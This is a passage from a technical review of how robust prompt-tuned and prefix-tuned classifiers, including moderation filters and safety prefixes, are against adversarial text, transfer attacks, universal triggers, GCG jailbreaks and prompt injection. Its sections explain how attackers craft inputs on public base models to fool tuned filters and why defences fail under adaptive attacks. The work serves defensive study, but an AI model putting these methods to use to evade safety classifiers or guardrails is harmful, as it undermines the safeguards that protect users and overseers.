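The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from worst-case versions of its training examples. A program can't take a gradient step from one word to another, so it moves the embeddings instead. For each text x it looks for the displacement r, of length at most ε, that raises the error most. It then changes the prefix P to reduce the error at the displaced point:

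minimum over P of: Σ [ maximum over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of: − log Pr( y | P, E(x) + r ) ]

Yang and Liu used ten steps for the inner search, which slowed training. On SST-2, 100 passes through the data took 1,770 minutes of GPU time instead of 370. On SNLI, which has about 550,000 training pairs, 25 passes took 267 hours instead of 23.

The benefit was modest. On SST-2, accuracy rose from 16.64% to 30.64% under word substitution and from 8.84% to 25.04% under TextBugger, but character changes still reduced it to 7.25% and triggers to 4.88%. On the other two datasets, accuracy rose by no more than eight points under any attack. Accuracy on unaltered text improved on all three datasets.

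Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, offer an explanation that fits this pattern. They found that most word-level edits leave a sentence close to the original in embedding space, while edits that break up a token often move it far outside the region that adversarial training covers. When they tested a LoRA classifier on words with a deleted letter, embedding-level training raised accuracy only from 60.67% to 60.84%. Training that also included one-character edits to the text, chosen using gradients, reached 65.14%. They tested random noise rather than attacks, and they did not test prefixes. But a trigger is even less like a small displacement, since it adds new tokens.

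The alternative is to train on attacked texts. After 100 passes through SST-2 with PWWS examples added, the prefix scored 56.62% under PWWS. Its resistance to other attacks peaked early, then declined. Under character changes, for example, it scored 42.12% after 20 passes and 23.01% after 100. Triggers still cut its score to 7.91%. Adding paraphrased examples took nearly 20 days of GPU time for a training set of only 6,920 sentences.

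Prefixes may also be unusually hard to train adversarially. Many adversarial training methods add a penalty when the classifier's predictions for the original and displaced text differ. The prefix's accuracy on SST-2 stayed at zero for all 20 passes with the stronger of two penalty settings, and briefly reached about 27% before falling back to zero with the weaker one. Yang and Liu suspect that a prefix has too few parameters for this to work. Basic adversarial training also helped full fine-tuning far more than prefix-tuning, raising the fully fine-tuned model's accuracy from 24.77% to 48.38% under word substitution and from 4.61% to 33.44% under character changes.

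Cohen and colleagues report an apparently opposite result. On a small set of bank customers' questions, adversarial training raised accuracy by an average of 19.6 points with LoRA and 0.9 points with full fine-tuning. However, LoRA's largest gain, 23.6 points, was on clean text. Adversarial training therefore seems mainly to have improved a classifier that had learned poorly from little data, rather than to have made it harder to fool.

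### A second prefix for every batch

Yang and Liu's own defence leaves the trained prefix unchanged and adds a second one while the classifier is in use. It has three steps.

1. Run the training examples through the model with the trained prefix and keep those it classifies correctly. At each layer, record the activation, a list of 1,024 numbers, at the position where the model is about to produce the label.
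2. For each layer, apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a cloud of points varies most. Keep the first few directions as the columns of a matrix V. Then Q = VVᵀ projects any activation onto the space that these directions span.
3. When a batch of messages arrives, add a new set of numbers P′ to the trained prefix and adjust P′ for five or ten steps to minimise Σ ‖H(I − Q)‖. Here H holds the batch's activations, one message per row, I is the identity matrix, and the sum runs over the lowest three layers. Then classify the batch with P + P′.

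The tuning needs no labels because it only has to reduce H(I − Q), the part of the activations that lies outside the usual directions. Suppose that, in two dimensions, the activations of correctly classified examples vary along the horizontal axis. An attacked message at (3, 4) lies 4 units off the axis, and tuning P′ is meant to reduce that distance. A message at (−3, 0) lies on the axis, so there is no distance to reduce, even if the negative side belongs to the wrong label. The loss measures only how unusual an activation is, so it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one.

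| Classifier with the defence | Unaltered text | Word substitution | Character changes | Paraphrase | Words and characters | Universal trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix, SST-2 | 92.59 | 50.36 | 44.65 | 58.54 | 46.68 | 85.72 |
| Adversarially trained prefix, SST-2 | 93.79 | 57.55 | 43.60 | 60.68 | 57.17 | 91.87 |
| Prefix, AG's News | 86.50 | 53.91 | 24.93 | 48.38 | 51.79 | 76.47 |
| Prefix, SNLI | 72.74 | 34.68 | 33.64 | 43.37 | 36.59 | 71.03 |

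The defence brings a large gain in accuracy against triggers, from 5.05% to 85.72% on SST-2. Against changes within the text, it raises SST-2 accuracy only to about the 50% expected from guessing, from 16.64% to 50.36% under word substitution and from 1.92% to 44.65% under character changes. Defended accuracy on SNLI is also about what guessing would get, which is 33%. On AG's News, the defence barely changes accuracy under character changes.

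The second prefix also affected the model's internal behaviour differently in the two cases. When words or letters had been changed, it led the last layer to spread its attention evenly over the input, though it is not obvious how this would recover a lost meaning. With triggers, it led the model to ignore the added words. The most important token was the same as in the trigger-free review at 71.63% of positions, up from 48.05% with the ordinary prefix.

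With the defense, classifying the SST-2 test set took 1.0 minutes instead of 0.3, and SNLI took 6.5 instead of 0.7. Yang and Liu describe the extra time as negligible compared with adversarial training. That is true of training, but a moderation service would incur the delay on every message. The stored projection matrices take up 12 megabytes, about six times as much as the prefix.

### What else is in the batch

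All messages in a batch share the second prefix, so the result for one can depend on the others. In the main experiments, every message in a batch had undergone the same attack. When messages were processed one at a time, accuracy on SST-2 under triggers fell from 85.72% to 73.09%, though batches of two or four did about as well as large ones. Accuracy under the other attacks changed little. The drop under triggers occurred partly because the method subtracts the batch's average activation before projecting, which it cannot do with a single message. Subtracting an average stored from the training data instead raised accuracy under triggers to 87.92% but lowered it by a few points under character changes.

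Yang and Liu imitated real traffic, which mixes harmless and attacked messages, by combining pairs of test sets and processing the messages one at a time. They used an adversarially trained prefix, with one fixed learning rate and number of steps chosen on development data containing triggers. On an even mix of untouched reviews and reviews altered by TextBugger, the defence raised accuracy from 60.65% to 69.71%. Choosing settings separately for each half would have raised it to 74.66%. The main results apparently rely on such separate settings, which an operator could not choose without knowing what attack is coming.

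The mixed results also show that the defence reduces accuracy on untouched reviews, which is not visible in the main table. When triggered reviews replaced the untouched half of the mix, the combined score rose slightly, from 69.71% to 70.04%. The defended classifier was therefore no better on untouched reviews than on triggered ones, and its accuracy on triggered reviews reached 87% even with settings chosen for triggers. Without the defence, the same prefix got about 94% of untouched reviews right. There is no sign of a similar loss on AG's News.

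Processing messages together could also let an attacker use one message to shift the shared prefix and change the verdict on someone else's message. Yang and Liu did not test this attack, but it cannot occur in their setting, which processes one message at a time.

### An attacker who knows about the defence

Yang and Liu seem to have generated the altered texts against the ordinary prefix and then run the same texts through the defended classifier. They used a standard toolkit with its default settings for four of the attacks. They describe no attack that accounts for the second prefix, which is tuned at test time, such as one that searches for text whose activations stay within the usual directions but lead to the wrong label.

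This omission matters a great deal, judging by results for similar defences of image classifiers. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022), Croce, Gowal and colleagues retested nine defences that run an optimisation on each input, using an attacker that knew the defence and had all its parameters. Yang and Liu draw on one of the nine, by Chen, Li and Zhang, to interpret their own method mathematically. Like theirs, it pulls activations back towards directions found by PCA or a similar technique. Its reported robust accuracy was 34.5%, but Croce and colleagues measured 5.6%. The undefended network scored 0.0%, so the defence helped a little, but it required 59 times the computation.

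Other defences in the study fell from 51.02% to 3.7% and from 65.07% to 12.6%. Four defences made networks that were already fairly robust slightly weaker. One defence failed against a simple attack that reused strong adversarial images built against the undefended network.

Images are easier to attack than text, because an attacker can change every pixel by a tiny amount in any direction. Yang and Liu's figures might therefore fall less far under an attack designed around their defence. Nobody appears to have tested this, so the 85.72% applies only to an attacker who doesn't know about the second prefix. Researchers working on images now often test their own defences against attacks of this kind. *ATAC* (2025) presents a test-time defence for the image model CLIP and includes two such attacks, one of which deliberately triggers the defence's correction step.

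### Whether other tuning methods hold up better

*Look Within or Look Beyond?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares tuning methods on AdvGLUE, a fixed collection of adversarial texts for standard language tasks. It uses two sizes of RoBERTa, a model that reads text in both directions. The tasks are sentiment (SST-2), recognising duplicate questions (QQP), inference between sentences (RTE and two versions of MNLI), and judging whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI). The table shows accuracy on the adversarial texts.

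| Task | Base, full | Base, prefix | Base, LoRA | Large, full | Large, prefix | Large, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 34.62 | 43.91 | 39.18 | 58.65 | 58.78 | 56.08 |
| QQP | 39.48 | 42.30 | 39.74 | 57.44 | 48.71 | 58.97 |
| MNLI | 31.48 | 23.14 | 27.27 | 54.54 | 55.02 | 51.23 |
| MNLI, other sources | 30.04 | 24.69 | 19.75 | 40.24 | 42.22 | 38.88 |
| QNLI | 42.12 | 47.97 | 37.16 | 52.64 | 60.48 | 58.10 |
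| RTE | 41.75 | 25.92 | 22.22 | 59.13 | 66.66 | 50.49 |

On RoBERTa-base the averages are 36.58 for full fine-tuning, 34.66 for prefix tuning and 30.89 for LoRA. Liu and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning is more robust and recommend it wherever resources allow. The evidence for ranking it above prefix tuning is weak, because prefix tuning beat it on three of the six tasks and would have the higher average, 36.40 against 35.55, if RTE were left out. Prefix tuning's results also changed with the model. On RoBERTa-base it was the best of the three methods on QQP and far behind full fine-tuning on RTE, while on RoBERTa-large it was the worst on QQP and the best on RTE. The printed averages for RoBERTa-large are 55.44 for full fine-tuning, 55.31 for prefix tuning and 53.96 for LoRA. However, the task scores for full fine-tuning and LoRA average 53.77 and 52.29, which would put prefix tuning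 first, so either some scores or the averages must contain a misprint.

Moving from the smaller model to the larger one added roughly 20 points for every method in the table, a far larger effect than the choice of tuning method had.

On SST-2, this seems to contradict Yang and Liu, who found prefix-tuning less robust than full fine-tuning, but the base models and the type of attack differ. Their five attacks were meant to find each classifier's own mistakes. AdvGLUE, like the crowdworkers' offensive messages, is a fixed set of examples, which favours classifiers unlike the ones its makers attacked.

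Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that tuning few parameters makes a model more sensitive to disturbance. The proof treats every such method as a shift of the model's weights within a restricted space. That describes LoRA well, but a prefix does not change the model's weights. The proof also disturbs the parameters, whereas an attacker changes the text. The experimental evidence on LoRA is also mixed, since Cohen and colleagues cite a 2025 Purdue University master's thesis that found LoRA more robust than full fine-tuning.

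### The effect of a new output layer

Raman and colleagues found that a classifier can be more robust when it answers with label words, as most soft-prompt classifiers do, than when it answers through a new output layer. They trained all of RoBERTa-base's weights, so their method is neither prompt tuning nor prefix tuning, despite its name. The usual approach adds an output layer with random initial weights. Theirs uses a written prompt to turn the task into filling in a blank, and the model's existing output layer scores the candidate words. The table shows accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The attack is TextFooler, which replaces words with similar ones.

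| How the model gives its answer | Unaltered text | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| New head of two layers | 80.6 | 28.2 |
| New head with only the small final layer | 81.3 | 37.4 |
| Label words, no prompt | 82.4 | 36.5 |
| Label words, one written prompt | 81.9 | 35.9 |
| Label words, average of four written prompts | 82.0 | 42.9 |

Removing the large, randomly initialized head accounts for more than half of the improvement, and averaging over several prompts accounts for the rest. The wording of the prompt and the choice of label words hardly matter. With "jack" and "john" as the two labels, the four-prompt version still scored 42.1%. The advantage disappeared when the researchers started from a RoBERTa with no pretraining. They argue that fitting a random head distorts what the pretrained layers have learned, while filling a blank resembles the pretraining task. Across three datasets and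 four attacks, prompts raised robust accuracy by eight points on average. Adding adversarial training raised it further, to 52.2% on BoolQ.

The main part of this argument doesn't apply to a frozen model, because a random head can't distort layers that don't change. A soft prompt therefore avoids the problem whichever output it uses. A guard that combines a new head with LoRA, as LoRA-Guard does, could in principle have this problem, but Raman and colleagues did not test one. Label words alone are clearly not enough for robustness, because Yang and Liu's prefixes used them and still collapsed.

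### Evidence on moderation and on larger models

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that searches for text to fool a prompt-tuned or prefix-tuned moderation classifier. The closest are the tests by Mozes and colleagues on offensive messages and by He, Zannettou and colleagues on misspelt toxic posts, but neither included an attacker who adapted to the classifier. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) notes a general lack of comprehensive research on how adapted models perform under attack. Even the sentiment results are for prefixes at every layer. Yang and Liu believe their defence would also work for soft prompts at the input, but they tested neither the attacks nor the defence on such prompts.

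There is a little evidence on other tuning methods from a safety task. Alderete and colleagues tested their 400-million-parameter classifiers on a fixed set of synthetic prompts that included jailbreaks. Guessing scores 50% on this set. Among the left-to-right models, LoRA reached 54.5% with a new head and 55.7% with a verdict word, while full fine-tuning reached 56.5% and 57.7%. Adding a one-sentence reason after the verdict in the training target had a much larger effect, raising LoRA to 69.0% and full fine-tuning to 68.7%. The ranking of the two methods can also depend on trivial features of the input. In one pair of models, putting ordinary safety prompts in capitals turned a lead of about three points for full fine-tuning into a similar lead for LoRA.

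Evidence on large models is almost as scarce. Raman and colleagues tested only models under a billion parameters because each attack took about a day on one GPU. Liu and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter model OPT-13B on 1,000 reading-comprehension examples and tested it on adversarial versions of the task. The share of exactly correct answers fell from 74.13% to 62.38% with full fine-tuning, from 75.29% to 61.52% with LoRA and from 69.63% to 59.63% with prefix-tuning. Prefix-tuning lost the least accuracy but started lowest. The adversarial texts were again fixed, so these mild declines don't show that a 13-billion-parameter model would withstand a thorough search for inputs that fool it.

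The sentiment and inference results show that freezing the model and training a prefix gives no protection in itself, and that a classifier with high accuracy on ordinary text can still fail almost completely under attack. They don't predict how often a moderation filter would fail, because the published accuracies average over every kind of misclassification, while someone attacking a filter only needs harmful messages to be classified as harmless. The altered message must also remain harmful to its reader, which rules out some of the substitutions that count as successes on film reviews.

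The agile classifiers also differ from Yang and Liu's in model size and amount of training data, which may have opposite effects on robustness. The best agile classifiers ran on PaLM 62B, and the jump between the two RoBERTa models suggests that size helps. But they learned from as few as 80 examples, while Yang and Liu's smallest training set had 6,920. Cohen and colleagues found that with fewer than 1,000 clean training examples, accuracy on text with swapped words sometimes fell by more than half. They were sorting questions into 77 categories with LoRA and two similar methods, so a yes-or-no filter should need less data, but how much less is unknown.

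## Attacks built on the shared frozen model

Three of the five attacks Yang and Liu ran used the finished classifier to search for inputs that fool it. Someone trying to get past a company's filter often can't search this way. But if the filter is a soft prompt on a public model, the attacker has everything except the prompt, which is 40,960 numbers for the T5 XXL classifiers.

There is a good argument that the missing numbers hardly matter. If some odd wording leads the shared layers to represent a threat as small talk, any component that relies on those layers has little information for detecting it. The counterargument is that attackers find such wordings by following gradients, and a soft prompt changes the gradients. An attack computed without the prompt may therefore alter the input in a way that doesn't affect the prompt-tuned classifier.

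The single attention head described earlier shows both effects. With a prefix, its output is o′ = λv₀ + (1 − λ)o, where λ is the prefix's share of the attention, v₀ is the prefix's value and o is the output without the prefix. A small change to the input therefore changes the output by about

Δo′ ≈ (1 − λ)Δo + (v₀ − o)Δλ.

In the first layer, anyone with the base model can compute Δo, but the second term depends on the prefix. With the earlier numbers, λ = 0.5, v₀ = 2 and o = 8, suppose the attacker finds a change that raises o by 0.1. If this also raises λ by 0.001, the real output rises by 0.05 − 0.006 = 0.044, and the attack transfers. If it raises λ by 0.01, the output changes by 0.05 − 0.06 = −0.01, and the attack slightly backfires. A real model has many heads in many layers, so only experiments can show which term is usually larger in magnitude.

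### Attacking with and without the prompt

The most direct test uses vision transformers, which cut an image into patches, turn each patch into a vector and process the vectors much as a language model processes tokens. A soft prompt can therefore go in front of the vectors. Eskandar, Imtiaz and colleagues (2024), in *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers*, tuned such prompts on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They used standard adversarial training and generated the altered images using the frozen model without the prompt.

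An attacker who ignores the prompt starts from an image x with label y and repeats the step

x ← x + η · sign( ∇ₓ L( f(x), y ) ),

where L is the classifier's error and η is a small step size. No pixel may end up further than a fixed limit from its original value. An attacker who has the prompt P uses

x ← x + η · sign( ∇ₓ L( f(P, x), y ) ).

The table gives accuracy in per cent. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a model's predictions for the original and altered images. For the prefix rows, the team also retrained the layer that turns image patches into vectors.

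| Training | Unaltered | One step, f(x) | Ten steps, f(x) | Ten steps, f(P, x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, soft prompt | 93.21 | 78.92 | 87.62 | 1.15 |
| Standard, prefix | 94.84 | 82.49 | 90.30 | 3.04 |
| TRADES, soft prompt | 89.79 | 79.65 | 84.87 | 1.01 |
| TRADES, prefix | 92.64 | 85.93 | 89.65 | 3.17 |

Including the prompt in the gradient calculation reduced accuracy from 87.62% to 1.15%. A developer who had tested only with f(x) would have wrongly concluded that the classifier was very robust.

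Eskandar and colleagues trained these prompts on images altered by the f(x) attack, so the prompts had adapted to that attack. Their high scores in the f(x) columns therefore give little support to the argument that a prompt breaks the transfer. The team did not report how ordinary soft prompts, tuned without adversarial training, fare against the same attack.

### Gradient obfuscation

Eskandar and colleagues attribute the false result to gradient obfuscation, a term from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018). A defence obfuscates gradients when it leaves the attacker without a useful gradient even though inputs that fool the classifier still exist. For example, if a defence rounds every pixel value, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, yet a large enough change to the pixels still alters the classifier's answer. Athalye and colleagues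 examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

A toy classifier with two pixels shows how the wrong gradient misleads a tester. Let the margin be the score of the right class minus the score of the wrong one, so that a positive margin means a correct answer. Suppose the margin is

m(x) = 3x₁ − x₂ − 0.4 without the prompt, and
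m_P(x) = x₁ + 3x₂ − 1.4 with it.

The attacker may change each pixel by 0.2. To reduce m, they should lower x₁ and raise x₂. To reduce m_P, they should lower both.

| Pixels | Margin without prompt | Margin with prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original: (0.5, 0.5) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Attack using f(x): (0.3, 0.7) | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| Attack using f(P, x): (0.3, 0.3) | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The attack that ignores the prompt fools the bare model but makes the real classifier more confident. The tester sees the margin rise and concludes that the classifier is robust, although another image within the permitted range would have fooled it.

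Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs of obfuscation. One is that a single-step attack does better than a many-step attack, which should be stronger. This happened in all four rows of the CIFAR-10 table. Another, which also happened, is that attackers without gradients do better than attackers with them.

However, the label fits only loosely. The prompted model has a usable gradient, and an ordinary ten-step attack succeeded as soon as the team used it. The earlier test had computed the gradient of a different model, which makes it a transfer attack. That would also explain the first warning sign, because, as Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) note in *Downstream Transfer Attack*, strong attacks tend to overfit the model they were built on and then transfer poorly. On this reading, prompt tuning doesn't hide anything from an attacker who has the prompt. The error is easy to avoid.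 Yang and Liu's adversarial training, for instance, included the prefix when searching for the worst displacement.

### How much a prompt can repair

Eskandar and colleagues then generated the training images with f(P, x). On CIFAR-10, a prefix trained this way scored 79.05% on unaltered images and 38.27% under the ten-step attack. AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, reduced its score to 19.90%, so the ten-step figure overstates the prefix's robustness. Full fine-tuning with ordinary adversarial training scored 82.42%, 53.41% and 34.77% on the same three tests.

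A soft prompt at the input did much worse, with 44.72% accuracy on unaltered images and 15.24% under attack, even with the better of two versions of the training method. To check that parameter count wasn't the only reason, the team distributed 96 vectors in different ways. Accuracy under attack was 18.34% with all 96 at the first layer and 25.17% with eight at each of the twelve layers. They suggest that a prompt at the input only gives the same vulnerable layers a different input, while a prefix changes what happens inside them.

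*Adversarial Prompt Distillation for Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports something similar for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Defences that tuned only the text prompt gave poor robustness, especially when the frozen image model was weak. Researchers still pursue prompt tuning as a defence because it takes little compute, and *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) lists adversarially trained prompts as one of two main families of training-based defence. The CLIP and CIFAR-10 results both support the view that much of the weakness lies in the frozen layers.

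### Transfer between tuned versions of one image model

Ruan, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Robustness of Parameter-Efficient Tuning for Image Classification*, measured transfer to soft prompts that had no adversarial training. They adapted one vision transformer to 19 image tasks, with 1,000 training images and 500 test images for each. They compared five methods:

- a linear probe, which trains a new output layer and nothing else
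- a soft prompt of 20 vectors at the input
- a serial adapter, which inserts small trainable layers after existing ones
- a parallel adapter, which places them alongside
- LoRA of rank 8.

The attack took five steps and could change each pixel by at most 1% of its range. The team built altered images on each version and then tested all five versions on them. The table gives mean accuracy over the 19 tasks. Each row is a version under attack, and the columns show which version the attack was built on. The figures without an attack are calculated from the team's results for groups of tasks.

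| Version attacked | No attack | Built on linear probe | Built on soft prompt | Built on serial adapter | Built on parallel adapter | Built on LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 56.27 | 22.95 | 29.87 | 36.66 | 32.29 | 37.27 |
| Soft prompt | 59.52 | 37.06 | 25.31 | 43.25 | 39.85 | 44.27 |
| Serial adapter | 67.43 | 52.84 | 52.44 | 31.32 | 40.05 | 49.98 |
| Parallel adapter | 68.72 | 49.81 | 49.85 | 40.71 | 31.00 | 49.41 |
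| LoRA | 67.72 | 53.07 | 53.04 | 49.14 | 47.75 | 32.03 |

Of the models here, the linear probe is closest to what an attacker could build with the base model and some labelled task data but without the prompt. Attacks built on the probe lowered the soft-prompt classifier's accuracy by 22 points, about two thirds of the 34-point drop from a white-box attack on the soft prompt itself. Against LoRA, they lowered accuracy by 15 points, about two fifths of the 36-point white-box drop. A soft prompt seems to leave the classifier closer to the public model than LoRA does, and therefore easier to attack using that model.

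Ruan and colleagues conclude that LoRA is the most robust to transferred attacks. Its accuracy averages 50.75% under attacks built on the other four versions, compared with 41.11% for the soft prompt. Most of that gap existed before any attack, because LoRA was already the more accurate classifier. The attacks lowered LoRA's accuracy by an average of 17.0 points and the soft prompt's by 18.4.

Rankings like these can also depend on when training stops. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand et al., 2025) tracked 231 image models during tuning, none of which used soft prompts. On one dataset, accuracy under a white-box attack rose to about 25% after 400 steps and then fell to about 10%, while accuracy on unattacked images stayed high.

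With a larger pixel budget and a better method, attacks on the base model can make tuned classifiers get most images wrong. The attack by Zheng and colleagues needs no labels or output layer. It changes the image slightly to make the pretrained model's internal vectors as different as possible from the original ones. They tested it on ten tasks and three pretrained models, allowing changes of about 4% of the pixel range. The tuned classifiers got 93.11% of images wrong after full fine-tuning, 95.22% after LoRA and 95.32% with parallel adapters.

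Zheng and colleagues conclude that freezing weights makes a tuned model more vulnerable to attacks built on its base model. But the difference is small and comes almost entirely from one of the three pretrained models. On another, full fine-tuning was the most vulnerable method by a small margin. Better evidence comes from a fourth base model that had been adversarially trained. Attacks on its tuned versions succeeded far less often, but the success rate was almost ten percentage points higher with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. The study did not test tuned prompts.

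### Triggers found in a pretrained language model

For text, the closest experiment to this situation is in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022). Finding universal triggers against a prefix-tuned classifier normally requires access to that classifier, but Xu and colleagues searched for triggers in the pretrained model alone. They hid words in Wikipedia text and looked for short token sequences that made RoBERTa-large worst at guessing the hidden words. They used no data from the tasks they planned to attack.

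They then tried the triggers on classifiers made by fine-tuning all of the same model's weights. These classifiers used a written template and label words, not soft prompts, and were trained on only 16 or 64 examples per class. An attack counted as a success if any of three triggers changed a correct answer.

| Task | Three sequences of five random words | Three five-token triggers from the base model |
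|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 17.7 | 36.0 |
| Fake news | 12.8 | 61.8 |
| Hate speech | 29.2 | 51.1 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 8.1 | 43.7 |
| Film reviews (SST) | 33.0 | 62.6 |
| News topics | 5.6 | 43.9 |

The mean is 49.9%, compared with about 18% for random words. Results varied widely between templates. The hate speech figure counts both harmless posts flagged as hateful and hateful posts classified as harmless. Many triggers were leftover website text, such as button labels and code fragments, which Xu and colleagues attribute to poorly cleaned pretraining data.

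Conventionally fine-tuned classifiers, which have a new output layer, were nearly immune. Triggers designed for them succeeded about 9% of the time, compared with 7% for random words. This complicates the finding by Raman and colleagues that label words make a classifier harder to fool. Their attacker searched for attacks using the classifier itself. When the attacker has only the base model, staying close to the pretraining task appears to make a classifier easier to fool, because its mistakes are easier to predict.

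A soft-prompt classifier usually relies on label words too, and its base model's weights stay frozen, so one would expect it to be at least as exposed. That is only an inference, and two other results limit it. More training examples reduced the attack's success rate, and triggers found in RoBERTa still worked about 41% of the time on classifiers built from BERT, so much of the weakness isn't specific to a shared base model.

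Because the triggers look out of place, a filter that deletes improbable words reduced their success on hate speech from 51.1% to 17.9%, but it also lowered ordinary accuracy by five points. *LinkPrompt* (2024) has since produced triggers that read more naturally and succeed more often, so such filtering would presumably be less effective against them.

### From base chatbots to tuned ones

Tan, Wen and colleagues studied chatbots more recently in *One Leak Away* (2025). They fine-tuned each of eight public chat models on five harmless tasks, such as mathematics and coding. Without querying the fine-tuned models, they then designed attacks to make them give harmful answers. They built some of the attacks with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to choose the words of an adversarial text.

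Averaged over the eight models, GCG succeeded about 50% of the time with full access to the tuned model and 22% with access only to the base. This large drop agrees with Lin's (2025) argument in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* that adversarial sequences overfit the model they come from. But Tan and colleagues developed an attack that favours texts likely to still work after fine-tuning, which the attacker estimates by tuning several copies of the base model. It succeeded 76% of the time without access to the tuned model and beat white-box GCG on every model, so white-box GCG underestimates the worst case.

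LoRA offered no more protection than full fine-tuning. On one tuning task, the improved attack succeeded on 66% to 85% of requests with LoRA, depending on the base model, which was equal to or up to four points higher than with full fine-tuning. Attacks usually worked best when they were built on the target's own base model, but many built on a different model still succeeded more than 60% of the time. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) also notes that attackers can optimise text on open models and reuse it on larger proprietary ones.

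These experiments concern chatbots that should refuse a request, and the tuning was unrelated to safety. Training a soft prompt to detect harm might change the relevant behaviour more than tuning on mathematics does. Tan and colleagues tested neither soft prompts nor guardrails.

### What a secret prompt is worth

For images, keeping the soft prompt secret gives some measurable protection against an attacker who can't query the classifier. In the experiments by Ruan and colleagues, the soft prompt kept 37% accuracy against the attacker with only the linear probe and 25% against the attacker with the prompt, a difference of 12 points. *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2024) also found that attacks on CLIP-like models depend on which text prompt the attacker assumes. Ruan and colleagues did not test an attacker who trains a substitute soft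 prompt on similar data, an obvious next step that would probably narrow the gap.

The protection largely disappears if the attacker can send queries. Eskandar and colleagues tested their prefixes against two attacks in which the attacker never sees the prefix. One transfers adversarial images made using a group of other models. The other relies on repeated queries that return only the predicted class. The figures are percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10.

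| Prefix trained with | Unaltered | Transfer attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training, using f(x) | 94.84 | 66.55 | 5.06 |
| Their method, using f(P, x) | 79.05 | 58.21 | 43.05 |

Attacks using only queries did almost as much damage to the first prefix as attacks with full access, which left 3.04%. A developer who tested only with transferred images would also have chosen the wrong prefix, because the weaker one scores higher on those images. Query attacks on text have fewer small changes to choose from, so a text filter might resist them for longer. An operator can also limit how many attempts each user gets.

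No published work seems to measure how much keeping a soft prompt secret protects a text classifier. The chatbot results suggest that secrecy would hinder an attacker who simply runs GCG on the base model, but would do much less against one who prepares for the tuning. Replacing a prompt after an attack may also help less than the prompt's small size suggests. If text behaves like the images in Ruan's experiments, most of the damage comes through the frozen model, which stays the same when the prompt changes.

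Tan and colleagues propose keeping part of the frozen model secret. Before fine-tuning, the defender uses a secret key to reorder and rescale the model's internal weights without changing any of its outputs. Fine-tuning then starts from different weights. On Llama 2 7B, this cut the success rate of their own attack from 69.6% to 18.2%.

Rescaling the model doesn't work as a defence for a soft prompt at the input. The rescaled model gives the same output as the original for any input vectors, including the prompt's, so the gradients with respect to the prompt are also the same. Training from the same starting values would therefore produce the same soft prompt, apart from rounding errors, and a classifier that makes the same mistakes. The defence depends on training the model's weights, which prompt tuning doesn't change.

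## Safety prefixes on the main model and how well they hold

The soft prompts in the experiments so far classify text or images. A developer can also put a learned prompt in front of the main model, where it changes the model's answers instead of filtering them. Some of these safety prefixes are meant to stop prompt injection, where the user is honest, and others to stop jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker.

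### Five vectors against prompt injection

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, trained a soft prompt of five vectors that makes a model ignore injected instructions. The company that releases the model would train the vectors and publish them with it. Developers whose products read untrusted web pages would put the vectors before every input, and other developers would leave them out.

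The training examples come from a public set of 51,000 instructions, many of which are paired with data to work on. Markers in the input separate the user's instruction from the data.

1. The model answers every example without any defence, and these answers become the training targets. Using the model's own answers keeps the vectors from changing its style.
2. A program leaves half of the examples as they are and inserts an extra instruction into the data of the other half, using two kinds of injection equally often. The target is still the answer to the user's instruction.
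3. The five vectors t start as random numbers. One pass through the examples adjusts them to minimise −log p(y | [t; x]), where x is the input and y is the target answer.

This is the loss that Lester and colleagues used for prompt tuning. Ordinary prompt tuning trains on one task, but here the instruction changes with every example, so the vectors have to encode a general rule about which part of the input to obey. They contain about 20,000 numbers, and training took an hour on four A100 GPUs.

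Nothing in this procedure searches for an injection that beats the current vectors, as adversarial training would.

### Hand-written and optimised injections

Chen and colleagues tested DefensiveToken against several other defences on four open models with seven or eight billion parameters each. Reminder adds a sentence telling the model not to obey instructions in the data, and Sandwich repeats the user's instruction after the data. TextGrad uses GPT-4o to rewrite a defensive prompt over 150 rounds. StruQ and SecAlign instead change the model's weights. StruQ uses the same data and loss as DefensiveToken, while SecAlign's loss also penalises the answer to the injected instruction.

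The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over the four models. TaskTracker has 31,000 hand-written injections and SEP has 9,100. InjecAgent has about 1,000 that try to make the model call a malicious tool. The last column measures usefulness on ordinary instructions as the share of answers that a GPT-4o judge preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's.

| Defence | TaskTracker | SEP | InjecAgent | GCG | Answers preferred |
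|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 79.6 | 26.6 | 95.2 | 29.8 |
| Reminder | 27.2 | 73.6 | 33.3 | 97.9 | 27.4 |
| Sandwich | 11.0 | 64.3 | 12.8 | 99.8 | 29.9 |
| TextGrad | 20.6 | 49.1 | 16.4 | 69.5 | 21.4 |
| DefensiveToken | 0.24 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 48.8 | 29.7 |
| StruQ, LoRA | 0.24 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 38.4 | 29.6 |
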